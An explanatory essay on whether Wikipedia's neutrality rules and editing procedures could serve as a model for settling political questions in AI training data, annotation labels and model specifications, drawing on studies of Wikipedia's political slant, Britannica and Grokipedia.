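# Wikipedia's neutrality procedures as a model for settling AI training data, labels and specifications

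## What is Wikipedia's neutrality procedure, and what has to be settled when an AI is trained?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers have written and revised since 2001. It has more than 300 language editions, and readers open its articles over 15 billion times a month, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou et al., 2025), a guide written mostly by staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site. The Foundation leaves day-to-day editing to volunteers, who decide what an article about a war, a tax or a sitting president contains and who also wrote the rules for deciding. Even the co-founder, Jimmy Wales, has no special powers over content. When he objected in November 2025 to the opening of the article "Gaza genocide", one editor replied that he should argue his position like anybody else, according to *A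 Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026).

People who train AI language models face similar disputes. They choose the text a model learns from, collect human judgments of its answers, and write down how it should behave. Any of these choices can favour one side of a political topic. Wikipedia's editors have spent 25 years settling such disputes by written procedure, so their procedure is an obvious one for AI developers to copy. Whether that would work depends on what the editors do in practice and how AI developers settle these questions now.

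### The three content rules

The neutral point of view, or NPOV, was the English Wikipedia's first written policy, dating from February 2001, as Risker (2026) notes in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, an article in the editors' own newspaper. The current English version requires editors to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic, and to do so fairly, in proportion and, as far as possible, without adding their own slant. A reliable source is a publication that editors accept as support for a given statement.

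Johnson and colleagues divide the rule into tone and due weight. The rule on tone says that editors should not state an opinion as a fact ("the greatest singer of the century") or present a fact as an opinion ("scientists believe that the Earth is round"). Due weight means that each view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources, so two views rarely get equal space. In the stock example, editors give the flat Earth idea no prominence in the article on the Earth, because almost no reliable source supports it. A separate article can describe the belief at length, since it has a long history. Editors weigh views by published sources rather than by number of believers, so a poll that found millions of believers would not by itself justify a paragraph in the main article.

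Wikipedia's no original research policy includes a rough test that Wales once offered for sorting views. If a majority holds a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent adherents. If hardly anyone holds it, it does not belong in the encyclopedia even if it is true, except perhaps in a side article.

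A neutral article therefore need not sit halfway between two parties. Johnson and colleagues say explicitly that editors should describe a controversy without resolving it or adopting a "middle ground". If most reliable sources support one party's account of the facts, a faithful summary will too, and supporters of the other party may call the article slanted. The sources don't have to be neutral either. A government press release presents one viewpoint, but it is good evidence of the government's position.

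Wikipedia's original neutral point of view policy aimed to present ideas in wording that both supporters and opponents, or at least the reasonable ones, could accept. The current policy tests the wording against published sources instead. The two tests can give different results, since a paragraph may match the literature closely and still anger half its readers. AI developers who ask for "neutral" answers have to choose between the same two tests, and often don't notice that there is a choice.

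Two further rules limit what editors can argue about. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that the material in an article comes from a reliable published source. An editor who adds or restores a statement must be able to show that such a source supports it, even if the editor is certain that it is true. Quotations need a citation in the text, and so does anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. Once someone has supplied a source in good faith, an editor who wants to delete the statement must name a specific problem with it. Editors may still agree to leave out a well-sourced fact because it adds nothing, and anyone who wants to include a disputed fact must get agreement to include it.

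The ban on original research covers a case that the other two rules miss. An editor could combine a reliable source for A with another for B so that the reader infers C, which nobody has published. Wikipedia's no original research policy gives the example of a sentence saying that the United Nations exists to keep the peace, *but* that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Replacing "but" with "and" and "160 wars" with "only 160 wars" turns the accusation into praise, though the facts are the same. Wikipedia allows neither version unless a reliable source has made the connection.

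Under these rules, editors ask who has published a view and how widely reliable sources share it, rather than who is right. Political opponents can often answer these questions together because they can look at the same page of the same book. If they disagree about what the page shows, they argue on the article's public discussion page and may then call in the wider community. Risker's article describes a proposed common standard for all language editions under which no consensus of editors could override neutrality. One editor objected in the comments that no neutral point of view exists and that "consensus" often ends up as a vote. The objection has some force, because even if consensus cannot override the rule, people still have to decide how to apply it to each sentence.

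### Where AI training needs a ruling

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers decide what to include and how often each part recurs. The collection usually includes Wikipedia, so a slant in its articles can pass into models whose developers never looked at those articles. The collection may also hold court rulings, party platforms, academic papers and forum arguments about voter identification laws, which require people to show an identity document before they vote. Unless the developer intervenes, each view on these laws gets weight according to how much text its holders have put online, which is also a rule of weight, though one that nobody argued for.

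The next decision concerns labels. Annotators are people who judge examples used to train or test an AI system, and a label is the judgment attached to an example, such as "toxic" or "answer A is better than answer B". Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a state's new voter identification law is a good idea, and the model produces two answers. Answer A gives one paragraph to supporters, who want to prevent fraud, and a paragraph of equal length to opponents, who fear that citizens without documents won't vote. Answer B summarises the published research on fraud and turnout, gives each finding space according to how well accepted it is in that research, and comes closer to one party's position on one of the two points. Annotators must decide which answer is more neutral.

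An annotator who thinks neutrality means equal time will choose A. One who applies Wikipedia's rule has reason to choose B, but only after checking that B reports the research fairly and that its placement of a turnout figure next to the date of the law doesn't imply a cause that no study has found. Some people would prefer the model to decline to answer. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), raters sorted model answers by how each approximated political neutrality, with refusal as one category. The two human raters agreed closely on a small sample of answers to political questions, scoring 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. So people can recognise which kind of neutrality an answer has, but developers still have to decide which kind to reward.

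Published tests of chatbots differ on this point. In a *Washington Post* investigation of six models, which The Decoder reported on in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out for presenting both political perspectives in 93 percent of cases. Answer A would do well on that measure, and B might not. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford and Dartmouth study that relied on readers' perceptions instead. More than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions, and on 18 of the questions both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Respondents found the answers less biased when the researchers had told the models to take a neutral stance. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, conceded that the method has a weakness, because users may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and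 may not see a correct one that way.

The remaining ruling is the model specification, a developer's written statement of how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In it, a developer can set a rule for all topics at once, which would settle whether a question about voter identification calls for two balanced cases, a summary of evidence or a polite refusal to take sides. Outsiders have started to press for particular wording. A Brookings commentary on the politicization of generative AI describes a US executive order that seeks to limit federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". On the voter identification question, a buyer might want B if truth-seeking mattered most to them, or A if they cared more about ideological neutrality.

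### The ordinary labelling routine

The chipmaker NVIDIA has described in detail how developers produce labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgments on about 40,000 pairs of model answers. The pairs covered general questions, science, programming and languages other than English. Politics was not a separate category, but the steps would be the same for the voter identification pair.

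The work starts with the developer writing guidelines on what makes an answer better, which the annotators then learn. NVIDIA hired more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. They could search the web to check a claim but could not consult a language model. Guidelines vary greatly in length. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory rated the political lean of 100 model answers after reading a one-sentence instruction and three sample cases. The stakes were low because the ratings served only to check an automated judge, but one sentence is little guidance on a question about which Wikipedia's editors have written a long policy and extensive commentary.

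Annotators then judge the answers separately. In NVIDIA's project, three to five people rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), or rejected both. Each annotator also wrote a justification of one or two sentences, but did not have to reply to anyone else's.

The next thing to settle is the aggregation rule, which turns several annotators' labels into the one the model trains on. Majority vote is a familiar rule, but there are many others. Wang and colleagues discarded a pair of answers if any annotator had rejected both. Otherwise they kept the three scores closest together, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and rounded the average of the three to a whole number.

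Suppose four annotators judge the voter identification pair, and two rate A better (−2) while two rate B better (+2). Any three of these scores span four points, so under this rule the pair is dropped from the data. If a fifth annotator also gives −2, three scores agree, the two at +2 become outliers, and the pair goes into training with the label "A is better". One more annotator has turned a pair that was too contested to use into a clear preference, and the label doesn't record the split.

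Wang and colleagues reason that a wide spread means the task was too subjective or that annotators overlooked something important. That is sensible for computer code, but for a political question the spread may be the most informative part of the result. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that the field habitually treats disagreement as noise for a vote or a statistical model to remove. Although they are advocates for keeping disagreement visible, the NVIDIA figures support part of their account. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, at 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, and Wang and colleagues list the removal of outliers and of high-disagreement pairs among the reasons. Developers can also select for agreement before labelling begins. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*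 (2025), OpenAI screened for annotators who agreed with one another at a high rate, 76 percent, when training GPT-3.

In the last step, training, developers usually fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the labels to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model scores far more answers than any workforce could read, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. A few hundred judgments about election laws can therefore affect answers about laws that no annotator saw.

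### What corresponds to what

| On Wikipedia | In AI training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Article text | Label | Text can set out several views; a label is one verdict |
| Policy page | Annotation guideline and model specification | Editors write their own policy; the developer writes the guideline and the specification |
| Editor | Annotator | Editors are volunteers; annotators are usually paid |
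| Discussion and consensus | Aggregation | Editors exchange reasons; aggregation combines scores |
| Cited source | Short justification, if any | Readers can check a citation; few people outside the project see a justification |
| Public edit history | Records of the developer or vendor | Anyone can read the first; the second are mostly private |

Article text and labels correspond less closely than they appear to in the table. Editors who cannot agree about a voter identification law can report two scholars' opposing views and cite both. Annotators cannot do this, because they have to enter a number.

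Payment changes what people do when they disagree. Wikipedia's editors choose their articles and can argue for as long as they want or stop whenever they like. Annotators commonly work under contracts with deadlines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a smaller order, worth about $500,000, delivered over six weeks. Munir and colleagues found reports of workers who gave the answer they thought the client wanted, because an honest but unusual judgment could cost them money. They also describe a shift towards having people check machine-proposed labels, where annotators tend to confirm any suggestion that looks plausible.

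Wikipedia also keeps a public record of the argument behind a disputed sentence, including who made it and which sources they cited. NVIDIA released its dataset and guidelines for anyone to use, which is more than many developers do, but there is no discussion page where readers can contest a label they think is wrong.

Corrections also take effect sooner on Wikipedia. The next reader sees an editor's fix to a sentence about the voter identification law, but correcting a label after training doesn't change the model until someone retrains it. Until then, the model keeps answering questions about the law as it did before.

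## Did Wikipedia's political articles become less partisan in its first decade?

Wikipedia's political articles did become less partisan on average, but most of the change came before 2006, and little of it came from editors correcting articles that already leaned one way. The main evidence comes from three papers by the economists Greenstein and Zhu. *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) scored the English Wikipedia's articles on American politics by their vocabulary. A second paper followed the same year, and a third, in 2018, compared Wikipedia with the Encyclopædia Britannica. In these papers, an article's slant is negative if its language leans Democratic and positive if it leans Republican. Bias is the absolute value of slant, so articles at −0.3 and +0.3 are equally biased.

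### The slant index

Greenstein and Zhu took their measure from a study of newspapers, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), which relied on the two American parties often using different names for the same thing. In Congress in 2005, Republicans called the federal tax on inheritances the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "estate tax" 195 times and "death tax" 35 times.

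Gentzkow and Shapiro used a program to count the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of what members say in Congress. They dropped phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers, such as the procedural "yield the remainder of my time". They ranked the rest by a chi-squared statistic, which is large when the two parties use a phrase at clearly different rates. A simple ratio would have favoured phrases that one Republican used once and no Democrat ever used. They kept the top 500 phrases of each length, 1,000 in all.

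Each phrase then needed a weight. As a measure of each member's ideology, Gentzkow and Shapiro used George W. Bush's share of the 2004 presidential vote in the member's district or state. For each phrase *p* they fitted a straight line between that vote share and the phrase's share of all the listed phrases the member used. The line has an intercept *a*ₚ and a slope *b*ₚ, and the slope is positive if members from Republican places use the phrase more. To score a new text, let *f*ₚ be the share of its listed phrases that are phrase *p*. Then, summing over all 1,000 phrases,

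score = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) ÷ Σ *b*ₚ²

The score estimates the Republican vote share in the district a newspaper would represent if it were a member of Congress.

An article with none of the phrases scores 0.49, so Greenstein and Zhu subtracted 0.49 from every score to put such articles at zero. They also reduced the weights of the nine most extreme phrases on each side, because a single use of "civil rights" or "illegal immigration" could otherwise determine the score of a short article.

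After the subtraction, an article's slant is the average of the fixed values given to the listed phrases in it, counting each use. With invented values of −0.3 for "estate tax" and +0.4 for "death tax", an article that uses the first three times and the second once scores (3 × −0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 4, or about −0.13. If an editor adds two quotations from senators who say "death tax", the score becomes (3 × −0.3 + 3 × 0.4) ÷ 6, or +0.05. This moves the article from the Democratic to the Republican side, although it may only have become fairer to the tax's opponents. A very short article that uses "estate tax" once scores −0.3, further from zero than either version of the longer one.

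Greenstein and Zhu's second paper, *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View* (2012), reports that 40.6 percent of the articles they could score contained just one listed phrase. The average newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample used the phrases more than 13,000 times in a year, yet Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that about 63 percent of the variation in slant was noise. Scores for single Wikipedia articles must be noisier still, so the index is more useful for averages over thousands of articles than for judging any one of them.

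A score of zero also isn't the same as Wikipedia's neutral point of view. Gentzkow and Shapiro say their index can compare newspapers with one another but not with a benchmark of unbiased reporting. If reliable sources mostly write "estate tax", an article that follows them will score as Democratic even if it gives every view its due weight.

### The average moved more than the articles did

Greenstein and Zhu began with the 111,216 articles that contained "republican" or "democrat" in January 2011. Removing those about other countries left 70,668 articles on US politics, of which 28,382, or 40 percent, contained at least one listed phrase. The articles had more than 17 million revisions, too many to score, so Greenstein and Zhu scored up to ten versions of each article.

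Their yearly averages, with the bias figures from the second paper, run as follows.

| Year | Average slant | Average bias | Versions scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | +0.03 | 0.19 | 290 |
| 2002 | −0.53 | 0.55 | 3,276 |
| 2003 | −0.18 | 0.30 | 960 |
| 2004 | −0.23 | 0.33 | 4,571 |
| 2005 | −0.10 | 0.24 | 9,733 |
| 2008 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 42,552 |
| 2010 | −0.07 | 0.21 | 51,210 |

Most of the early Democratic lean had gone by 2005, and it shrank little over the next five years. Greenstein and Zhu liken the remaining lean to that of newspapers with a strong Democratic slant, such as the San Francisco Chronicle.

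The figure for 2002 is strange because adding back the 0.49 gives −0.04, which would describe a district where Bush won a negative share of the vote. The formula can produce such a value only if many articles contained strongly Democratic phrases and little else from the list. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly left the Chicago Defender out of their newspaper data because it lay more than 13 standard deviations from the average, and a large share of its matches came from one phrase, "African American". A batch of short articles with one such phrase each could have skewed Wikipedia's 2002 average in the same way.

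Other figures in the second paper also fit this explanation. When Greenstein and Zhu weighted articles by the number of revisions they received that year, the average slant for 2002 shrank from −0.53 to −0.15, so the extreme scores belonged largely to pages that editors seldom revised. The later trend also looks less encouraging after weighting, with average bias at 0.07 in 2003 and 0.14 in 2010. The 2003 figure rests on few articles, but the weighted figures don't show a steady fall in bias on the most revised pages.

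Greenstein and Zhu grouped articles by year of creation to find the source of the overall decline. Articles from 2002 had an average slant of −0.53 in their first year and −0.29 when they were eight years old. Those from 2004 onwards started between −0.03 and −0.05 and mostly stayed near there. Greenstein and Zhu conclude that the average moved mainly because new articles with the opposite slant joined the old ones. Their figures suggest that the old articles were diluted as much as they were offset, since none of the later groups leaned Republican on average in its first year. Each later group contained articles on both sides that nearly balanced, and together these groups far outnumbered the articles from 2002.

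Individual articles changed much less. Greenstein and Zhu could score both the first and last versions of 12,902 articles. About 57 percent of these had no change in slant, and only 9 percent crossed from one party's side to the other's. Greenstein and Zhu also report that 68 percent of all articles with more than one version had no change in slant, but most of those had no listed phrase in either version.

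However, the contrast between new articles and revision is less sharp than their summary suggests. In the first paper's table of first and last versions, 15,434 articles had no listed phrase at the start and at least one at the end, more than half of all the articles with a score in 2011. These articles acquired a measurable slant through later editing, and about 10,800 of them ended up on the Republican side. Editors thus contributed to the final balance by adding text to articles that had no score, and only slightly by correcting articles that already had one.

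### Neutral on average, slanted one by one

Suppose an encyclopedia has 100 political articles, each with a slant of −0.4. New volunteers then write another 100 articles, each with a slant of +0.4, and nobody edits the old ones. The average slant is now zero, but the average bias, meaning distance from zero in either direction, is still 0.4. If editors had instead rewritten the original 100 articles until each scored zero, both averages would be zero.

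Wikipedia fell between these two cases. In 2010 its average bias was three times the size of its average slant, so much of the apparent neutrality came from articles that offset one another. Some of the remaining bias is surely noise from articles with one or two phrases, but topics also differed consistently. In January 2011, articles on civil rights averaged −0.16 and those on trade +0.06.

Greenstein said in *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), an article in his business school's magazine, Kellogg Insight, that someone who wanted a complete and unbiased view wouldn't necessarily get it from a single page. He added that most users read more than one page, but it was an open question how often articles with different slants link to each other.

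The same problem is worse for labels, because training uses each label for a particular question and answer. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 political labels and finds that half favour answers Democrats would prefer and half favour answers Republicans would prefer. If all the labels on voter identification lean one way and all those on gun control lean the other, the reward model will learn both leanings, even though the dataset is balanced overall. Someone who asks the chatbot about voter identification will then get a slanted answer, and the opposite slant on gun control won't offset it.

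Opposite errors can cancel out in training when they fall on nearly identical examples, because the model learns roughly their average. They don't cancel when the direction of the error depends on the topic, as it partly did on Wikipedia. The total is therefore not enough to show whether labels are neutral. A developer has to compare them topic by topic, and preferably also have people check individual items.

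### Did more eyeballs help?

Wikipedia's supporters thought its articles should improve because of a principle programmers call Linus' Law, usually worded as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." It is named after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Jimmy Wales applied the same idea to encyclopedias in 2005, when he predicted that readers would one day want articles that hundreds of people had reviewed.

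Greenstein and Zhu tested two versions of the law. In the narrow version, an article becomes less biased as more people work on it. In the broad version, bias also falls when the work is spread more widely among them. They related each article's bias to several measures of attention while holding constant its topic, year of creation and number of listed phrases. They also used a statistical correction because only articles with a listed phrase have a score.

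| Measure of attention | Change in bias when the measure rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Number of different contributors | 18 percent lower |
| Number of revisions | 12 percent higher |
| Page views | No clear effect |
| How evenly contributors share the revisions | 6 percent higher |

Bias was lower when more people had made a given number of revisions, and higher when the same number of people had made more revisions. Greenstein and Zhu think the second result may reflect edit wars, in which opponents keep undoing each other's changes. The two effects partly cancel on pages with both more editors and more revisions. People who read a page without editing it don't seem to make it more neutral, and the number of references made almost no difference. An article's topic and year of creation predicted its bias much better than any measure of how people had edited it.

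The finding about contributors supports the narrow version, but it has two weaknesses. First, an article's measured bias can fall as it gains phrases, even if the article becomes no fairer. If every phrase is worth either +0.3 or −0.3 and an even-handed writer uses the two kinds at random, an article with one phrase will always have a bias of 0.3. An article with two phrases will have a bias of 0.3 half the time and zero the other half, which averages 0.15. Articles that attract more contributors tend to grow and collect more phrases, so their measured bias can fall for this reason alone. The control for the number of phrases removes some of this effect, but probably not all, because it assumes that each extra phrase has the same proportional effect. Second, the direction of causation is uncertain. Greenstein and Zhu themselves ask whether an article's slant affects how much attention it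 gets.

We can learn little about political diversity from the failure of the broad version, because Greenstein and Zhu measured how evenly edits were spread across accounts. A hundred Democrats who each made one edit would count as widely dispersed. The data can't show whether it helps to have political opponents edit the same article.

Even if attention from editors reduces bias, few articles got much of it. Half of all revisions went to 2,333 articles, or 3.3 percent of the sample, while the least edited 27 percent got 1 percent of revisions. The 18 percent reduction in bias is associated with about 330 additional contributors to an article, which is a very large number by the standards of AI training. In NVIDIA's labelling project, three to five people judged each pair of answers.

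### The comparison with Britannica

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compared Wikipedia with Britannica, because a decline in Wikipedia's average doesn't show whether its articles were more or less partisan than an ordinary encyclopedia's. The study matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with Britannica articles on the same subjects, collecting both on the same day in June 2012. The titles were identical in 73 percent of the pairs. Matching removes a difficulty with the earlier papers, because a topic that attracts partisan language should do so in both encyclopedias.

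Wikipedia was slightly more Democratic than Britannica, with an average slant of −0.06 against −0.02, and twice as biased, at 0.14 against 0.07. In 19 of the 23 topic categories, the difference in slant was too small to distinguish from chance. The main exceptions were civil rights, education and government, where Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats.

Article length accounts for much of the gap in bias between Wikipedia and Britannica. The Wikipedia articles averaged 4,113 words and the Britannica articles 1,778, and a longer article has more chances to include a listed phrase. When Greenstein and Zhu held length constant, the gap fell from 0.074 to 0.023. They also found that Wikipedia was less biased than Britannica per word.

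The result per word is weaker than it sounds, because some of Wikipedia's advantage comes simply from the length of its articles. An article's score is already an average over its phrases, so it doesn't rise with length. If two articles contain the same mix of phrases and one is twice as long, the longer one will have half the bias per word, even though a reader would find the same leaning in both.

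Britannica's advantage on the main measure also calls for caution, because the study counts articles without a listed phrase as having zero bias. About 73 percent of the Wikipedia articles contained a listed phrase, compared with 34 percent of the Britannica articles. Dividing each encyclopedia's average bias by its share of articles with a phrase gives roughly 0.19 for Wikipedia and 0.21 for Britannica, so among those articles the two were about equally biased. Britannica did better overall because most of its articles had no listed phrase, and the index gives the same score to a carefully neutral article and one too short to contain a phrase such as "estate tax".

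Doubling the number of revisions to an article was associated with a modest fall in bias, of about 0.01. The average Wikipedia article in the sample had gone through 1,924 revisions by 839 contributors. In an earlier draft, *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2014) report that the quarter of articles with the most revisions matched their Britannica counterparts in slant and bias, but the median article did not.

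In the draft, Greenstein and Zhu also suggest that Wikipedia's articles are long because its editors often settle disagreements by adding the missing view, since extra text costs almost nothing. Britannica's editors had a fixed number of printed pages, so they had to remove a page for every one they added. The explanation is plausible, but Greenstein and Zhu inferred it from article length and phrase counts and didn't follow the disputes themselves.

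The main results held up under several checks. An experienced copy editor went through the 1,000 phrases and found that 638 had a real alternative, such as "estate tax" for "death tax". Others, such as "Saddam Hussein", only name a subject. Using only the 638 phrases gave similar results. Using Britannica's 2001 edition for the 2,855 articles that already existed then also gave similar results, which rules out that Britannica's experts were responding to Wikipedia.

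### Did the neutrality rule cause the change?

The neutrality rule may have helped, but these studies can't show that it did. The rule is almost as old as Wikipedia, so editors wrote practically every article in the data under it. There is no earlier period, or similar encyclopedia without the rule, to compare with. The rule was also already in force in 2002, when the measured lean was greatest. The lean could have declined afterward because editors gradually learned to apply the rule, but many other things that changed in those years could also explain the decline.

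One possible explanation is a change in who was editing. In Kellogg Insight, Greenstein suggested that early contributors were disproportionately college students with fast campus connections, or that a group of opinionated Democrats happened to arrive first. As more of the country came online, new volunteers would have brought other views, and the average slant could have moved towards zero even without a neutrality rule. Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2016) later studied the slant of individual editors in *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators*.

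Comparing Wikipedia with Britannica doesn't isolate the effect of Wikipedia's neutrality procedures either, because Britannica also differs in its authors, its paid editors and its limits on length, and has its own standards of balance. Greenstein and Zhu acknowledge that they can't tell which element of either encyclopedia's governance produced the difference between their articles, and they suggest that future researchers look for a policy change that altered one element at a time. AI developers could test a neutrality rule more directly by giving the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, only one of which works under the rule, and comparing the labels.

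The measure may account for some of the trend, because its list of phrases never changes. Greenstein named "Obamacare" and "death panels" as examples of partisan language, but both come from later arguments over Barack Obama's health care law, so a list drawn from speeches in 2005 can't contain them. An article full of slogans from 2010 could therefore score zero. The list also includes phrases that ranked as partisan only by accident of that year's speeches. "Rosa Parks" is among the most Democratic phrases and "Grand Ole Opry", the name of a country music show, is among the most Republican, so an article about either would look partisan. Ageing vocabulary might explain part of the small decline after 2005, but it doesn't explain the much larger drop before then well, because the list was closer to the language of those years.

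About 42,000 articles had no score. In the 2012 papers Greenstein and Zhu mostly treated them as unmeasured, but in the comparison with Britannica they treated such articles as neutral. Greenstein told Kellogg Insight that follow-up work favoured treating them as neutral. If he is right, Wikipedia's average slant in January 2011 was nearer −0.04 than −0.09, and its political coverage was more neutral than the main figures suggest. But a list of phrases can't detect when an article favours a politician by leaving out a scandal.

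The sample also omits articles that editors had deleted before January 2011, because Greenstein and Zhu chose only from those that still existed then. If editors deleted the most partisan articles first, the early years were more partisan than the table shows. The yearly figures end in January 2011 and the comparison with Britannica ends in June 2012, so researchers have had to use other measurements for later years.

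## Is Wikipedia neutral today, and compared with what?

Recent studies suggest that the English Wikipedia treats liberal politicians slightly more favourably than conservative ones, but is closer to neutral than Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that its owner promotes as less biased. It is harder to establish how far Wikipedia is from neutral, because the answer depends on what researchers compare it with.

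### Four possible baselines

Suppose an article on a voter identification law spends 600 words on research that found little fraud and 200 words on the supporters' case. If the two parties in the state are equally strong, the article will look slanted to anyone who compares it with the parties. If three quarters of the published research also found little fraud, it will look neutral to anyone who compares it with reliable sources. Another encyclopedia might split the space evenly, and Wikipedia would look slanted by comparison unless the other encyclopedia had ignored the research. Readers are a fourth possible baseline. They would probably see the article as unfair in a state where most people support the law, but might not where most people oppose it.

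Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to choose a baseline carefully and explain their choice, because no neutral body of knowledge exists to compare Wikipedia with. They favour reliable sources as the baseline because the neutrality rule requires editors to represent them. Most of them work for the Wikimedia Foundation, so it is unsurprising that they judge the site by its own rule. They admit that this baseline is hard to apply.

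It is difficult to decide which sources to use when judging an article's neutrality. Comparing the article with the sources it cites shows whether its editors summarised them fairly, and comparing it with everything they could have cited shows whether they picked sources that suited them. Neither comparison helps if journalists ignored a story. Editors are responsible for leaving out a finding about voter fraud that many newspapers or journals covered, but if none covered it, they had nothing to cite. Johnson and colleagues want researchers to separate these cases because the remedies differ.

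Most quantitative researchers avoid the problem by measuring tone, which they can judge from the article alone. To measure due weight, they would have to find out what the article leaves out. Whole articles can also be missing. If editors write up only one party's scandals, the coverage is slanted even if every article is fair.

### Sentiment towards politicians

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, measured the tone of Wikipedia's text about 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations. Rozado relied largely on existing lists to avoid hand-picking the terms, and collected up to about 200 paragraphs for each from an October 2022 copy of the English Wikipedia. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo labelled the sentiment towards the person or organisation in each paragraph as positive (1),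 neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the term's score was the average of these labels. A senator with 40 positive, 130 neutral and 30 negative paragraphs would score (40 − 30) ÷ 200, or +0.05.

Left-leaning names scored higher than right-leaning ones among US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and news organisations, and among Western prime ministers. Rozado found no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

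Rozado describes the overall tendency as "mild to moderate" but also reports substantial effect sizes in most categories. Both descriptions can be right because the effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If senators' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each party, a gap of 0.05 between the parties gives a *d* of 0.5, which researchers usually call a medium effect. The same gap would result if the model labelled one paragraph in 20 positive instead of neutral.

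A difference in sentiment doesn't show that editors broke the neutrality rule. A fair article about a senator convicted of bribery will contain negative paragraphs. If one party had more scandals in a period, or newspapers covered its scandals more, its politicians will score lower in a faithful encyclopedia. Johnson and colleagues object to most uses of sentiment analysis for a similar reason. They say the method doesn't separate the tone of a text from the views and events it reports, and usually can't distinguish a neutral sentence about a death from a hostile sentence about a harmless subject. They recommend it only for closely matched texts, such as an article and the sources it cites, which Rozado didn't compare.

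Rozado answers a related objection, that right-wing figures may make more negative statements, which Wikipedia then reports. Other researchers dispute that conservatives are more negative, and Rozado told the model to rate how the text treated the person, not what the person said. This answer deals with quotations but not with events such as an indictment, which reflects badly on a politician however carefully an editor words the paragraph about it.

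The model is another source of doubt. Rozado tested it on 24 terms with obvious connotations, and it rated mentions of Nelson Mandela as mostly positive and mentions of Joseph Goebbels as mostly negative. Judging whether a paragraph about a tax vote favours a senator is much harder. Rozado also notes that language models show strong political preferences after developers train them on human judgments, as OpenAI did with gpt-3.5-turbo. The model might therefore rate the same sentence differently depending on the politician's party. Researchers could check this by swapping the names in a sample of paragraphs.

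The British result is also hard to explain if editors simply dislike the right, because they would presumably dislike Conservative members of parliament too. Rozado suggests that American politics is more polarised, and warns that some British politicians share a name with other people, which would blur any difference.

Rozado then looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to how people use them. Political names close to positive words in embeddings made from Wikipedia alone also tended to be close to positive words in OpenAI's, with a mild to moderate correlation. OpenAI's models may have picked up the pattern from Wikipedia. Rozado concedes that something else could have influenced both, and newspapers are an obvious candidate.

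### One model in place of a crowd

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles, whereas many editors write Wikipedia's. Since the two encyclopedias cover many of the same subjects, researchers can compare them article by article, as Greenstein and Zhu did with Wikipedia and Britannica. But if Grokipedia is further to the right than Wikipedia, the comparison alone won't show whether Grokipedia added a slant or removed one.

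Mohammadi and Yasseri compared the sources cited in nearly 18,000 of the English Wikipedia's most-edited pages with those in Grokipedia articles on the same topics, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). Grok had extensively rewritten the material in 66 percent of the pairs, and these articles were longer and more complex but had fewer references. Overall, both encyclopedias drew on left-leaning news sources to a similar degree, but Grokipedia cited more right-leaning ones in articles on religion, history, literature and art.

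Citations are only an indirect guide to what an article says, because an author may cite a newspaper to dispute it. The evidence from citations is also incomplete. Johnson and colleagues mention an analysis of 29 million Wikipedia citations in which researchers could find a political rating for only 16.6 percent.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, collected 1,394 pairs of articles on people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Four language models read each article and rated it on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour, using a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's rule. In the table, "biased" means any rating other than neutral.

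| Model acting as judge | Grokipedia articles rated biased | Wikipedia articles rated biased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85% | 65% |
| Grok | 34% | 30% |
| Mistral | 21% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 10% |
| Average | 39% | 29.7% |

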